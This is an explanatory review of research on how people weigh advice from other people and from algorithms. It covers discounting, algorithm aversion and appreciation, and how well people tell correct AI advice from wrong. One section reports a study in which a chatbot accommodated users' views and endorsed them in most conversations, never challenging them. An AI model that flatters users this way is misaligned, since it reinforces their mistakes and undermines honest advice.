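People tend to give less weight to advice that is far from their own opinion. In Yaniv's second study, 48 students received other students' guesses that were on average 24, 50 or 94 years from their own. His third study used artificial advice at roughly similar distances. In both he divided the students into two equal groups by the accuracy of their first answers. The average weights were:

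| Students | Near advice | Intermediate advice | Far advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| More knowledgeable, second study | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| Less knowledgeable, second study | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| More knowledgeable, third study | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| Less knowledgeable, third study | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.30 |

In both studies, the more knowledgeable students gave less weight to advice that was further from their own estimates. The other students did so only in the third study. The 2015 experiments on distance showed that people can also give little weight to advice that is very close to their own estimates.

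Yaniv suggests that when knowledgeable people hear an opinion far from their own, they think "I guess the advisor is wrong", while less knowledgeable people think "I guess I am wrong". Both reactions make some sense, because in the second study the knowledgeable students' first answers were off by 35 years on average, compared with 64 years for the other students.

A rule that works on average can still fail badly on a particular question. Suppose a knowledgeable student guesses that the Suez Canal, which opened in 1869, opened in 1865, and the advisor says 1790. With a weight of 0.17 on the advice, the student's estimate moves 13 years, to 1852. A weight of 0.33 would have moved it 25 years, so the distance effect has limited the damage from the advisor's large error.

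Suppose another knowledgeable student confuses the canal with something else and guesses 1794, while the advisor correctly says 1869. The advice is again 75 years away, so the student moves 13 years to 1807 and is still wrong by 62. In both cases the student sees only a large disagreement, which doesn't show who is mistaken. The same rule therefore blocks both wild errors and the corrections that a badly mistaken judge most needs. It also gives little protection against a wrong answer close to what the judge already believes.

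Advice from several people could help a judge work out who is mistaken, but judges do not make full use of it. Yaniv and Milyavsky, in *Using Advice from Multiple Sources to Revise and Improve Judgments*, showed students two, four or eight other guesses. The students tended to ignore the guesses furthest from their own. Ignoring outliers can improve accuracy, but it works better to drop the guesses furthest from the group's consensus, because a judge whose own guess is the outlier will otherwise discard the best advice.

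### Why do people discount advice?

Yaniv argues that people discount advice because they know the reasons for their own opinion but not for the advisor's. This fits his finding that knowledgeable students discounted advice more, since they could presumably recall more evidence for their first answers.

Soll and Mannes (2011), in *Judgmental aggregation strategies depend on whether the self is involved*, tested the explanation that people favour their own estimates because they know the reasons for them. On some questions, they secretly swapped the labels, presenting the participant's own estimate as the advice and the advice as the participant's estimate. Participants gave more weight to whichever number was labelled as their own, whereas the explanation predicts that they would favour the number they had actually produced. In the same experiment, participants often ignored advice when revising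 their own estimate but averaged when combining other people's estimates, so they evidently knew how to average.

Overconfidence fits these results better. People who think they are more accurate than an average advisor will give the advisor less than half the weight. Gino and Moore (2007), whose results Løhre and Halkjelsvik report, found that people gave advice weights of 0.41 and 0.39 on easy tasks but 0.52 and 0.54 on difficult ones, where people tend to underrate themselves relative to others. Yaniv objects that a self-serving bias would not explain why people with less knowledge take more advice. But people can overrate themselves in general and still realise they know little about a particular subject.

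A third possibility is anchoring, the tendency to start from one number and adjust too little. It could explain why judges who compromise stay too close to their first estimates, but it doesn't easily explain why so many judges keep their estimates unchanged, or why swapping the labels changed which number they favoured, unless the label determines which number they start from.

### Is discounting a mistake?

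In the experiments, people would usually have been more accurate if they had taken more advice. Jaquiery, in *Behavioural responses to advice contexts*, argues that judging people by this result takes too narrow a view of the problem they face. Outside the laboratory, advisors may be careless because they do not have to live with the decision, or they may want to mislead. In Jaquiery's computer simulations of evolving populations, agents came to discount advice when some advisors were misleading or less accurate, or when it was unclear how to interpret an advisor's confidence. A default preference for one's own opinion could therefore be a sensible precaution. Cognition and Culture's *Decision-making for a social world* makes a similar argument, that other people may not work for a person's good as that person's own mind does.

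Jaquiery then tested whether people adjust their caution to the advisor. Participants guessed dates and got advice from two advisors. The experimenters described one advisor as always giving the best advice it could and the other as sometimes trying to mislead, but a computer generated both advisors' answers in the same way. Participants rated each answer for honesty before making a final decision.

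Participants were more suspicious of the advisor with the bad description. Even when they rated an answer as honest, they gave it an average weight of 0.48 if it came from that advisor and 0.67 if it came from the trusted one. This experiment had only 17 participants after exclusions. A second experiment, with 46 participants, used groups of advisors instead of individuals, and the corresponding weights were 0.44 and 0.55. In both experiments, participants more often rated an answer as deceptive when it was far from their own guess. When they rated an answer from the trusted advisor as honest, they generally moved almost all the way to it, however distant it was.

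These results show that people can adjust their caution to what they believe about an advisor. They don't show that evolution gave people a general habit of discounting advice, an idea Jaquiery acknowledges is still speculation. In the first experiment, the advice was wrong by about 8 years on average and the participants' first guesses by 19, so rejecting an answer was usually a mistake. The participants had been warned about deception, but they had little to judge the advice by except its label and its distance from their own guess.

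Discounting all advice equally reduces the influence of good advice as much as bad, so whether it is rational depends on the advisors a person is likely to meet. The students in Yaniv's experiments had good reason to expect honest advisors.

### What happens when the stakes are high

In most of these experiments, students answered in private for small rewards. Løhre and Halkjelsvik studied advice-taking on a Norwegian television game show, *Alle mot 1* ("All against 1"), where contestants can win up to 100,000 kroner, or about $10,000. A contestant estimates an unusual quantity, such as how far a cow walks in 24 hours, and wins the round if the estimate is closer to the truth than the average guess of viewers using an app. Three times in the show, the contestant can get advice from family and friends, celebrities in the studio, or the average guess in their hometown.

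On average, the 49 contestants gave advice a weight of 0.58, which was more than they gave their own estimates. They adopted the advice completely 22 per cent of the time and rejected it completely 12 per cent of the time. They also saved their requests for advice until the valuable later rounds. None asked for it in the first round, but about 85 per cent did in each of the last two.

The advice hardly helped the contestants. On a scale from 0 to 100, their average error was about 22 points, and it would have been the same if they had ignored the advice or always adopted it. Giving equal weight to their own estimate and the advisor's would have reduced it only to 21. The advisors were no more accurate than the contestants, and the two erred in opposite directions in only 30 of 147 cases, so averaging could cancel out little of the error. Contestants also gave advice no more weight when their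 own estimates were further from the truth.

High stakes are only one possible reason contestants gave the advice so much weight. The questions were also very hard, contestants could talk to some of their advisors, and hundreds of thousands of people were watching. Within the final round, contestants with more money at stake did not give the advice more weight. But Løhre and Halkjelsvik suggest that contestants may have wanted to avoid sole responsibility for a costly mistake, the same motive that Harvey and Fischer inferred in their experienced judges. This motive would make people more willing to follow advice when an error matters most, whether or not the advice is right.

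## Do people give machine advice less weight than human advice, or more?

Careful experiments support both answers. In some, people show algorithm aversion, relying less on a machine than on another person or themselves even though the machine is at least as accurate. In others, they show algorithm appreciation, giving the same advice more weight when they believe it came from a machine. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the experiments compared the machine with different things and only some let people see it make mistakes.

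The belief that people distrust machines predates the experiments. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey recount in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015) that the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed 20 forecasting studies in 1954, on subjects such as academic performance and parole violations, and found that statistical formulas did better than human judges. In a later analysis of 136 studies, formulas outperformed people by about 10 per cent. Yet experts and lay people often still preferred human forecasts, and researchers had many explanations but little evidence about which was right.

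### Losing confidence in a model after seeing it err

Dietvorst and colleagues asked 361 people to act as admissions officers at a business school. Participants read real application data, such as test scores and interview ratings, and predicted the percentile of each student's performance among classmates. A statistical model made predictions from the same data.

The experimenters randomly divided the participants into four groups. One group saw the model's forecasts for 15 students alongside the true results. Another made its own forecasts and saw the true results, a third saw both sets of forecasts, and a fourth skipped this stage. Before forecasting ten more students' results, everyone chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would count for all ten. They earned $1 for each counted forecast within 5 percentiles of the true result.

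The model's predictions for those ten students were off by 22 percentiles on average, and the participants' by 27, so the model was the better choice to bet on. But people who had seen the model's results were much less likely to bet on it than people who had not, even if they had seen it predict more accurately than they did.

In two further experiments, the model had a larger advantage. Participants estimated where US states ranked by number of departing airline passengers, and their errors were nearly twice as large as the model's. Seeing the model perform still made people less willing to choose it. Among those who had seen the model do better, the drop could have been due to chance in the first experiment, which had 410 participants, but it was clear in the repeat, which had 1,036.

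Participants also rated their confidence from 1 to 5. In the admissions experiment, confidence in the model averaged 3.04 among people who had seen no forecasts and 2.49 among those who had seen only the model's. People's confidence in themselves averaged 2.70 in the group that had seen no forecasts and 2.47 in the group that had seen only their own, a difference that could be due to chance. Dietvorst and colleagues compare this pattern to a driver who forgives their own bad choice of route but stops trusting a GPS that makes the same mistake.

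On average, participants who had seen the model's errors were about as confident in the model as in themselves. Most people who were equally confident in both chose the human forecasts.

These experiments show how people react to a forecaster's record, but they don't test whether people can reject its bad forecasts and keep its good ones, because each participant made a single choice for the whole batch. Dietvorst and colleagues did collect data that could have tested this, by asking participants to guess after each of the later forecasts whether they or the model had come closer to the truth. But the researchers treated the question as exploratory and do not discuss the answers.

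### The same number under two labels

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, used the judge-advisor procedure instead. In their first experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, received advice of 163 pounds (he weighed 164), and guessed again. Half read that the advice was the average estimate of earlier participants, and half read that an algorithm had calculated it from those participants' estimates. Both descriptions were true, because the algorithm took an average.

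The experimenters repeated the comparison with other tasks and other wordings:

| Task | Weight of advice from people | Weight of advice from an algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing a person's weight | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Predicting a song's place in the charts | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| Predicting how someone would rate a possible date | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| Guessing a person's weight, with one other participant as the human advisor | 0.35 | 0.50 |

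People gave the algorithm's advice more weight every time, even in predicting romantic attraction. Logg and colleagues also asked 119 researchers, mostly reached through a mailing list on judgment and decision-making, to predict the result of the dating experiment. On average, the researchers expected human advice to get 0.14 more weight than the algorithm's, but it got about 0.11 less.

In these experiments, participants gave the algorithm about as much weight as people give advice in general, which averages 0.39. That is far too little for an average of many estimates. Logg and colleagues made this point with another 671 people, whom they told exactly where the advice came from. The human advice was one guess chosen at random from 314, and the algorithm's advice drew on all 314. Participants gave the single guess a weight of 0.24 and the algorithm's advice 0.34.

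One other person's guess should get a weight of about 0.5, but participants gave it 0.24, which is 0.26 too little. If the 314 estimates were independent and each as accurate as the participant's own, their average should get a weight of 0.997. Participants gave the algorithm 0.34, about 0.66 too little. People share some of their errors, which would lower the ideal weight, but it is unlikely to fall as far as 0.34. The same participants therefore gave the algorithm more weight than another person, but still too little relative to their own estimates.

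Professional experience did not make people better at using an algorithm's advice. Logg and colleagues gave four questions to 301 lay people and 70 professionals in US national security, many of whom made forecasts as part of their jobs. The lay people again gave more weight to the algorithm than to human advice. The professionals gave little weight to either, which is closer to a general refusal of advice than to a dislike of machines. The two groups' forecasts were about equally accurate with human advice, but the lay people's were more accurate when the advice was labelled as an algorithm's. The groups differed in more than experience, since all but three of the professionals were men.

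### What people compare the machine with

Dietvorst and colleagues mostly asked people to choose between a machine's judgment and their own, and found that people were averse to the machine after seeing it make errors. Logg and colleagues mostly compared a machine's advice with other people's, before participants had seen either perform. Whom the machine was compared with and whether participants had seen it perform could each affect the results, and the two papers contain some evidence for separating these effects.

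Logg and colleagues tested whether people rely on a model less when the alternative is their own estimate rather than someone else's. They used the airline task but left out the stage in which people saw forecasts and results. Among people choosing between the model and another participant, 88 per cent let the model determine their bonus, compared with 66 per cent of those choosing between the model and themselves. Both groups had almost the same confidence in the model, but people trusted their own estimates more than another participant's.

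Dietvorst and colleagues found a similar effect of self-confidence when they varied how they paid participants in the admissions task. Participants who earned money for any forecast within 20 percentiles of the truth, an easy target, chose the model less often than those with stricter targets. They did so because they were more confident in their own forecasts, and they were no less confident in the model. Some apparent distrust of machines is therefore the ordinary overconfidence that also leads people to discount human advice.

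However, overconfidence does not explain the effect of seeing errors. In their last experiment, Dietvorst and colleagues had 354 people choose between the model and an earlier participant. These people were more willing to bet on the model than others who had chosen between it and themselves, but seeing the model's results still made them less willing to do so.

Most people are not averse to an algorithm's advice if they have not seen how it performs. Logg and colleagues point out that in the original algorithm aversion experiments, participants who had seen no forecasts either chose the model more often than the human or were indifferent. Later papers nevertheless cite those experiments as proof that people distrust algorithms in general.

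The choice of human advisor also matters. In the appreciation experiments, the human advisors were mostly ordinary participants with no special knowledge of songs or body weights. Logg and colleagues describe an older study by Promberger and Baron in which people imagined being patients and more often followed a recommendation to have an operation when it came from a doctor than from a computer. That preference may reflect a judgment about medical skill, so it is weak evidence of a bias against machines unless the doctor and the computer are equally accurate.

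### What the meta-analyses found

In *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* (*Psychological Bulletin*, 2025), Qin, Zhou and colleagues pooled 163 studies. Their capability-personalization framework predicts appreciation only when people think that AI is more capable than a person at the task and that the task doesn't require attention to someone's individual circumstances. Detecting fraud in millions of transactions might meet both conditions, while psychotherapy might fail the second even for someone who considers the machine very capable.

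The pooled results fit this prediction. Where both conditions held, people favoured AI by 0.27 standard deviations, a small effect. Otherwise, they favoured humans by 0.50, a medium effect. This helps explain why neither aversion nor appreciation holds across all tasks. The dating experiment is harder to explain this way, because predicting whether two particular people will like each other seems to call for personal treatment.

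Both conditions concern what people believe about AI, and those beliefs may be wrong. People may overrate a machine and favour it on a task it does badly, or underrate it and take advice from a less accurate person.

Another meta-analysis, described in the American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI*, compares studies that ask bystanders to evaluate advice with studies that ask people to decide whether to follow it. Bystanders showed no preference between human and AI advice, but people who had to decide strongly preferred human advice.

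An oracle's users are decision-makers, so this evidence suggests they will prefer human advice. They may want someone to share the responsibility if things go wrong, a motive psychologists have also inferred in experiments with human advisors. Sharing blame with a machine may be harder. But participants in the appreciation experiments also had to decide how far to follow the advice, often with a bonus at stake. They gave more weight to the algorithm's advice than to human advice, so having to decide doesn't always produce aversion.

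### Preferring one advisor and following another

People may say they prefer one source and still be influenced as much by another, so experimenters have to ask people which advisor they would like and then measure how they use advice from each.

In two experiments, with 138 and 578 participants, Musso and Kappes (2023) asked people which kind of advisor they preferred, then had them play an investment game with advice from either a human or an AI. The game ran for 32 rounds in the first experiment and 26 in the second, and they measured how far participants integrated the advice into their decisions. The practical question in *AI Advice-Taking in Financial Decision-Making*, which describes the experiments, is whether people who prefer a human advisor also make less use of an AI's advice once they have it. Advice can improve people's poor financial judgments, and aversion to AI would be an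 obstacle only if they do.

*AI Appreciation and Financial Advice* (2025) reports three incentivised experiments in which 1,176 participants received investment recommendations from either ChatGPT or a financial professional. Those advised by ChatGPT followed the recommendations more often and were more satisfied with them. But when participants in one experiment could choose their advisor, a majority picked the professional.

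The explanation offered there is that people are unsure what AI can do until they see its recommendations. If so, their choice of advisor reflects their general impression of AI, while their response to the advice also reflects its content. In Logg's experiments, by contrast, the advice was identical under both labels, so only the labeled source could have affected how people responded.

People valued ChatGPT's advice less when they saw how the investments were doing, apparently because the results distracted them from the quality of the recommendations. People similarly lose confidence in a model after seeing it make errors, but investment results are a poor guide to whether advice was sound, since a sensible investment can lose money in a bad month.

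By contrast, another study of investors found that they preferred human expertise. According to the University of Auckland's *Do investors trust AI for stock market predictions?* (2024), Gertjan Verdickt and Francesco Stradi showed 3,600 people in the United States predictions for the S&P 500 share index from human analysts, AI systems or a combination of the two. Readers have little to judge a share index forecast by except who made it, which may be why the source mattered more here than in the experiments with ChatGPT. People's willingness to follow ChatGPT over a professional may therefore not extend to other kinds of advice.

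### When the advisor can talk back

Most advice in these experiments was a single number or recommendation. But chatbots usually give advice in conversation, where they can answer objections and adapt to what the user says.

In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), Maier, Wong and colleagues entered participants in a lottery for £97 and asked how much they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some discussed it with another participant, and some didn't discuss it with anyone. The study had 572 participants, including the advisors. The experimenters told everyone truthfully what kind of partner they would have.

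Participants rated the AI about 0.9 standard deviations higher than the human advisors, both on trustworthiness and on how convincing its advice was. Yet average donations were £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice, and the differences were small enough to be chance. Participants preferred the AI here and human advisors in the investment experiments, but in both cases their preference was a poor guide to how much the advice influenced them.

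When Maier and colleagues asked the model directly how it would divide the money, it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. But when it suggested an amount in conversation, it proposed £36.70 on average, almost the same as the human advisors' £35.90. Maier and colleagues conclude that the model had accommodated the user's point of view. An advisor that does this is less likely to change the user's decision, so it would be a mistake to conclude that people had resisted the AI.

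The AI explicitly or implicitly endorsed what the user was doing in 87 per cent of conversations, compared with 47 per cent for the human advisors. It never openly challenged the user, and the human advisors rarely did. Participants noticed that the AI was more agreeable. But the more an advisor, human or AI, seemed to agree with them, the less manipulative they thought it was. If people take agreement as a sign of honesty, they may be least suspicious of a machine when it repeats their own mistake.

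The experiment also does not rule out a small effect of the AI on donations. The researchers compared the hypothesis that donations were the same with AI advice as with no advice against an alternative, and the data were only about 2.4 times as likely under the first. More than a third of the people advised by a human did not believe they had been talking to one, but the donation results changed little when the researchers excluded them.

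Participants respond differently when the machine is instructed to change their minds. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which people discussed matters of opinion, such as whether morning or evening is the better time to exercise. They believed they were talking either to an AI or to another person, but a language model wrote all the replies and was instructed to argue against the participant's initial position. People argued less and were persuaded more when they believed their partner was an AI.

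Tomaino traces this to a belief that an AI cannot be persuaded. In pilot studies, people described AI as having either no real opinions or fixed ones, so they saw little point in trying to change its mind. But someone looking for a counterargument may find a reason why the advice is wrong, and people who see an oracle as a machine not worth debating may skip this check. These studies cannot show how many errors get through as a result, because the question of when to exercise has no correct answer.

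### What a discount on machines does to bad answers

A preference for human advice affects which advisor people consult. Those who don't consult a machine avoid its mistakes but also miss its correct answers. Many people do not get to choose, because an employer or a website supplies the machine's answer. The experiments with investment advice from ChatGPT suggest that once those people have the answer, their stated dislike of machines may do little to limit its influence.

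If people do give machine advice less weight, they do so whether the advice is good or bad. The security professionals in the study by Logg and colleagues received both kinds. On one question, the advice gave a 20 per cent chance that Tesla would deliver more than 80,000 electric cars in 2016, and the company fell short. On another, it gave a 12 per cent chance that a North American country, the EU or one of its members would impose sanctions over a cyber attack or cyber espionage before the end of that year, but one did so on 29 December.

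Suppose someone starts at 50 per cent on both questions. If they give the advice a weight of 0.4, they end at 38 per cent for Tesla and 35 per cent for the sanctions. With a weight of 0.1, they end at 47 and 46 per cent. The lower weight leaves them closer to the truth about the sanctions but further from it about Tesla. They could have done better on both by giving the Tesla forecast more weight than the sanctions forecast, but they would have needed a way to tell which was wrong, and they couldn't tell that from knowing that both came from an algorithm.

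In signal detection terms, a general distrust of machines raises people's threshold for accepting advice (c) but does not change how well they tell good advice from bad (d′).

People who turn away from a machine after seeing it make errors are responding to evidence, but in the experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, this led them to choose the less accurate forecaster over the more accurate one. This aversion also depends on people finding out that the machine was wrong. Logg and colleagues note that the accuracy of some forecasts, such as those about climate change or wars, may not be known for years or even decades. Until then, users have no errors to put them off, and most of the lay participants preferred the algorithm when they had seen no errors.

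## Can people tell correct machine advice from incorrect advice?

People tell correct machine advice from incorrect advice only a little better than chance. In *Beyond AI advice* (2026), Berger, Analytis and colleagues reanalysed 41,809 decisions by 1,229 people from ten datasets. Dermatologists judged photographs of skin lesions, and endoscopists classified growths filmed during colonoscopies. Other participants judged whether hotel reviews, videos and political headlines were genuine, whether a book or beer review was positive, and whether an offender would be rearrested. The researchers coded every answer as one of two options, or as right or wrong.

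The AI was right 77 per cent of the time on average. Its accuracy ranged from 52 per cent on the headlines, where the researchers counted its many "unsure" verdicts as errors, to 87 per cent on the hotel reviews.

### When the person and the AI disagree

People's own answers differed from the AI's on about a third of the questions. In those cases they did some screening, adopting the AI's answer 34 per cent of the time when it was right and 20 per cent of the time when it was wrong.

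For 1,000 questions, the averages work out roughly as follows, assuming that people never change an answer the AI agrees with:

| AI's answer | Person's own answer | Questions | Person ends up with the AI's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 560 | 560 |
| Right | Wrong | 210 | 71 |
| Wrong | Right | 130 | 26 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 100 | 100 |

The 80 per cent rejection rate applies only to the 130 wrong answers that contradict the person. On another 100 questions, the person has already made the same mistake as the AI, so the advice gives them no reason to reconsider. In total, people act on 126 of the AI's 230 wrong answers, or 55 per cent. They get 735 questions right, compared with 690 without advice and 770 if they accepted all of it.

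Berger and colleagues estimate people's discrimination (d′) and response bias (c) for each dataset. Applying the same formulas to their pooled rates of following correct and incorrect advice, 34 and 20 per cent, gives a d′ of about 0.43 and a c of about 0.63. Both figures are rough, because the datasets differ a lot and pooling people with different thresholds tends to underestimate d′. Still, 0.43 is far below the 3.3 that a person would need to follow 95 per cent of correct answers and only 5 per cent of incorrect ones.

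### Why an 80 per cent rejection rate is mostly stubbornness

The people who rejected 80 per cent of the wrong advice also rejected 66 per cent of the correct advice. Across all the disagreements, they rejected about 71 per cent of the AI's advice. Someone who rejected 71 per cent of the advice at random would also reject 71 per cent of the wrong advice, so the ability to tell good advice from bad accounts for only about 9 percentage points of the 80 per cent.

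The positive c also indicates a general reluctance to switch. Without that reluctance, people with the same d′ would reject fewer than 60 per cent of the wrong answers that contradicted them.

The reluctance also lowers accuracy. When the person and the AI disagreed, the AI was right about 62 per cent of the time. To be right as often as possible, people with a d′ of 0.43 would have needed a c of about −1.1. They would then have accepted 91 per cent of the correct advice but rejected only 18 per cent of the wrong advice. A c of 0.63 is best only if adopting a wrong answer does about twice as much harm as rejecting a right one. That may be true of some medical decisions, but it seems unlikely for beer reviews.

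In a fact-checking experiment, Agarwal and Moehring (2025) found that people responded too little to the AI mainly because they overestimated how precise their own information was, and less because they underestimated the AI. The same overconfidence also leads people to discount advice from other people.

The rates are less certain than one might expect from the number of decisions. In six of the datasets, the same people answered with and without advice, so the researchers could see who switched. In the other four, different people did, and Berger and colleagues inferred the adoption rates from the difference between the groups. Even the observed switches may not reflect the advice in the colonoscopy datasets, where doctors saw the clips again at least two weeks later, this time with the AI's diagnosis. A doctor who simply reached a different conclusion on the second viewing would usually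 look like one who had followed the AI.

### Knowing the answer is different from spotting the error

When a question has only two possible answers, advice that contradicts a person's initial answer is correct exactly when that answer was wrong. Comparing how people treat correct and incorrect advice therefore also compares how firmly they hold wrong and right opinions.

People tend to be surer of their answers when they are right, and this alone can make them appear to screen advice. Suppose people never consider whether the advice makes sense, but keep every answer they are sure of and switch on half of those they are unsure of. If they are unsure of 40 per cent of their right answers and 68 per cent of their wrong ones, they will adopt 20 per cent of the incorrect advice and 34 per cent of the correct advice, which are the pooled rates from the ten datasets.

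For comparison, Berger and colleagues also looked at how other people, who had not seen the AI's answer, would settle each disagreement. These people sided with the AI 71 per cent of the time when it was right and 53 per cent when it was wrong, a d′ of about 0.48. Seeing the advice apparently did not make people better at telling whether it was right.

People who are confident of the right answer can reject wrong advice, but only on questions they would have got right without the machine. This way of screening advice doesn't help them on questions where they have no firm opinion.

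### Fake guidance about faces

*Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making* (2026), by Pearson, Dror and colleagues, shows how badly people can confuse correct and incorrect advice. In the experiment, 295 people judged whether 80 faces were real photographs or computer-generated. Each face came with a prediction, which some participants were told came from an AI and others were told came from people. The researchers had made up the predictions so that exactly half were correct, and each face had a correct prediction for some participants and an incorrect one for others.

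Participants given AI guidance agreed on average with 30.5 of the 40 correct predictions and 17.9 of the 40 incorrect ones. Participants with human guidance did about the same. Pearson and colleagues conclude that people used the guidance strategically, relying on it when it was useful and disregarding it more often when it was not.

But someone who never looked at the guidance would produce a similar result. In an earlier study, people without guidance judged such faces correctly 67 per cent of the time. A person with that accuracy would agree with 67 per cent of the correct predictions (26.8 out of 40) and 33 per cent of the incorrect ones (13.2 out of 40), which gives a d′ of 0.88. The participants with AI guidance had a d′ of about 0.85, so their apparent screening was no better than that of a person who ignored the advice.

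They were also no more accurate, at 66 per cent. Compared with someone who ignores the guidance, they agreed with 3.7 more correct predictions and 4.7 more incorrect ones. The guidance influenced them somewhat, but it moved them towards wrong answers about as much as towards right ones.

Participants also reported how they had used the guidance, and their reports support this reading. The figures combine those who had human and AI guidance:

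| Reported use of the guidance | Correct predictions agreed with, out of 40 | Incorrect predictions agreed with, out of 40 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 29.6 | 20.1 | 62 per cent |
| Sometimes | 30.8 | 17.1 | 67 per cent |
| Never | 29.6 | 14.0 | 70 per cent |

People who said they had ignored the guidance had the highest d′ for screening it, which would make no sense if d′ reflected only how people assess advice. These self-reports are imperfect, since people who said they always followed the guidance did not agree with all 80 predictions. People also chose how much to use the guidance, so those who were good at judging faces may have seen less need for it.

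Pearson and colleagues also found that, among participants given AI guidance, those with more favourable attitudes to AI had a lower d′. They found no link between trust in people and d′ among participants given human guidance. They describe d′ as the ability to tell real faces from synthetic ones, but they calculated it by comparing answers under correct and incorrect guidance. A low score could therefore come from poor judgment of faces, a tendency to be misled by the guidance, or both.

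### Clinicians who saw an AI's diagnosis

The medical studies in *Under what influence* (2026), by Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, use the full judge-advisor procedure. The researchers report 330 clinicians and more than 15,000 decisions, although the descriptions of the four studies add up to 314 people.

Two odds ratios summarise the disagreements between clinicians and the AI. The self-anchoring ratio is how often clinicians kept a wrong diagnosis despite correct advice, divided by how often they switched to the correct one. The automation-bias ratio is how often clinicians gave up a right diagnosis for a wrong one from the AI, divided by how often they kept it. Across the four studies, the self-anchoring ratio was 2.00 and the automation-bias ratio was 0.19.

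Approximate adoption rates follow from these ratios. If clinicians stuck to a wrong diagnosis twice as often as they switched, they adopted about a third of the correct advice that contradicted them. A similar calculation gives about a sixth for wrong advice. These rates are close to the 34 and 20 per cent in the ten datasets. The studies differed widely, however:

| Study | Clinicians | AI accuracy | Correct advice adopted (approx.) | Wrong advice adopted (approx.) |
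|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endoscopy videos | 274 | 80 per cent | 34 per cent | 17 per cent |
| Heart traces (ECGs) | 21 | 70 per cent | 51 per cent | 23 per cent |
| Knee MRI scans | 12 | 80 per cent | 13 per cent | 2 per cent |
| Spine X-rays | 7 | 78 per cent | 83 per cent | 16 per cent |

Radiologists reading knee scans rejected about 98 per cent of the wrong AI advice that contradicted them, but they also rejected about 87 per cent of the correct advice. Counting only the wrong advice they accepted would therefore overstate how well they screened it. The advice hardly changed their decisions, although they were 79 per cent accurate by themselves and had little reason to think they were much better than the AI.

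The orthopaedists reading spine X-rays came closest to telling correct advice from incorrect advice. They adopted most of the correct advice and little of the incorrect advice, and the AI's help halved their odds of an error. But only seven took part, and each saw 12 images, so a few different decisions would change the result considerably. The endoscopy study supplied about 12,000 of the decisions and largely determines the pooled figures.

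Campagner and colleagues propose a single score for how appropriately people respond to advice, after allowing for chance. The pooled score was −0.05, slightly worse than chance on their reading, but this understates how well people screened the advice. When a clinician and the AI agree on a correct diagnosis, the clinician gets credit only for becoming more confident, so a doctor who was certain throughout gets none. The score also assumes that confidence would rise half the time by chance. The orthopaedists scored −0.22 even though their adoption rates were the best of the four groups. The ratios are a better guide because they depend only on what people decided when the AI contradicted them.

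### Giving every answer the same weight

People screen machine advice poorly partly because they don't adjust the weight they give it enough from one answer to the next. In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026) studied people who sometimes know something relevant that an algorithm does not. These people tended to average their own prediction with the algorithm's, giving the algorithm about the same weight whether or not they had valuable information of their own. The researchers call this naïve advice-weighting.

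Suppose an algorithm forecasts that a shop will sell 100 umbrellas in each of the next two weeks. The manager expects to sell 180 in the first week because she knows about a nearby outdoor festival that isn't in the algorithm's data. She expects to sell 140 in the second week, but only on a hunch. The shop sells 190 in the first week and 105 in the second.

If she gives the algorithm a weight of 0.5 both times, she predicts 140 and 120, and is wrong by 50 and 15. She would have been wrong by only 10 and 5 if she had used her own forecast for the festival week and the algorithm's for the ordinary week. No constant weight gets close to that, because raising it makes her festival-week prediction worse and lowering it makes her ordinary-week prediction worse.

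The festival is an easy case for human screening, because the manager knows exactly what the algorithm has missed. If people don't change how much weight they give the algorithm's advice even in this case, they miss some of the errors they are best able to catch.

A constant weight is also compatible with the modest screening in the ten datasets. Suppose a person always gives the AI's probability a weight of 0.3 and their own a weight of 0.7, and the AI puts an 80 per cent chance on the answer they rejected. If they were 90 per cent sure of their own answer, the combined probability that it is right is 69 per cent, so they keep it. If they were only 55 per cent sure, the combined probability is about 45 per cent, so they switch. If they are usually surer when they are right, they will adopt more correct advice than incorrect advice, even though they give all advice the same weight.

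### Did participants have a fair chance?

In *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful* (2025), Hullman, Kale and Hartline argue that researchers often blame people for failing at tasks that nobody could have done well with the information supplied. They ask whether a perfectly rational person who saw only what the participants saw could work out the best response. That person would need to know the options, how the researchers will score each answer, and enough about how often each outcome occurs with each kind of advice.

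An imaginary study illustrates the problem. People decide whether to book flights with the help of an AI that predicts delays. They know that the AI is 80 per cent accurate and that each mistake costs them 50 cents. They also see a "confidence" figure for each prediction, but they don't know how common delays are or exactly what the figure means, so even an ideal judge could not calculate the chance that a particular flight will be late. If the researchers then count every case in which someone followed a wrong prediction as over-reliance, they are judging participants by information they withheld from them.

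Hullman and colleagues examined 46 experiments on AI-assisted decisions published between 2018 and 2021. Their test applied to 39 of these, all of which drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only seven of the 39 gave participants enough information in every condition, and another three did so in some conditions. In 25 of the 39, the experimenters also scored answers by a different rule from the one that determined participants' rewards. A participant who did well by the rule they knew about might therefore have scored badly in the published results.

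The objection weakens any claim that people were irrational to reject so much correct advice. A person who doesn't know how accurate an AI is may reasonably prefer their own opinion. In the experiment on faces, participants never learned that half the guidance was wrong, and they received £5 however well they did. Their answers don't show that they used the guidance either badly or strategically.

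This criticism doesn't apply to some other results. Hullman and colleagues accept that a properly randomised experiment can show what effect advice has, even if it can't show that people reasoned badly. In the face experiment, the researchers varied which faces had correct guidance, so they could measure its effect directly. Participants with AI guidance were right 76 per cent of the time when it was correct and 55 per cent when it was not. In the ten datasets, advice raised accuracy by about 5.5 percentage points on questions the AI got right and lowered it by about 5.3 points on questions it got wrong. The criticism also doesn't apply to the count of wrong answers that people act on, because those answers do the same damage whether or not the user could have known better.

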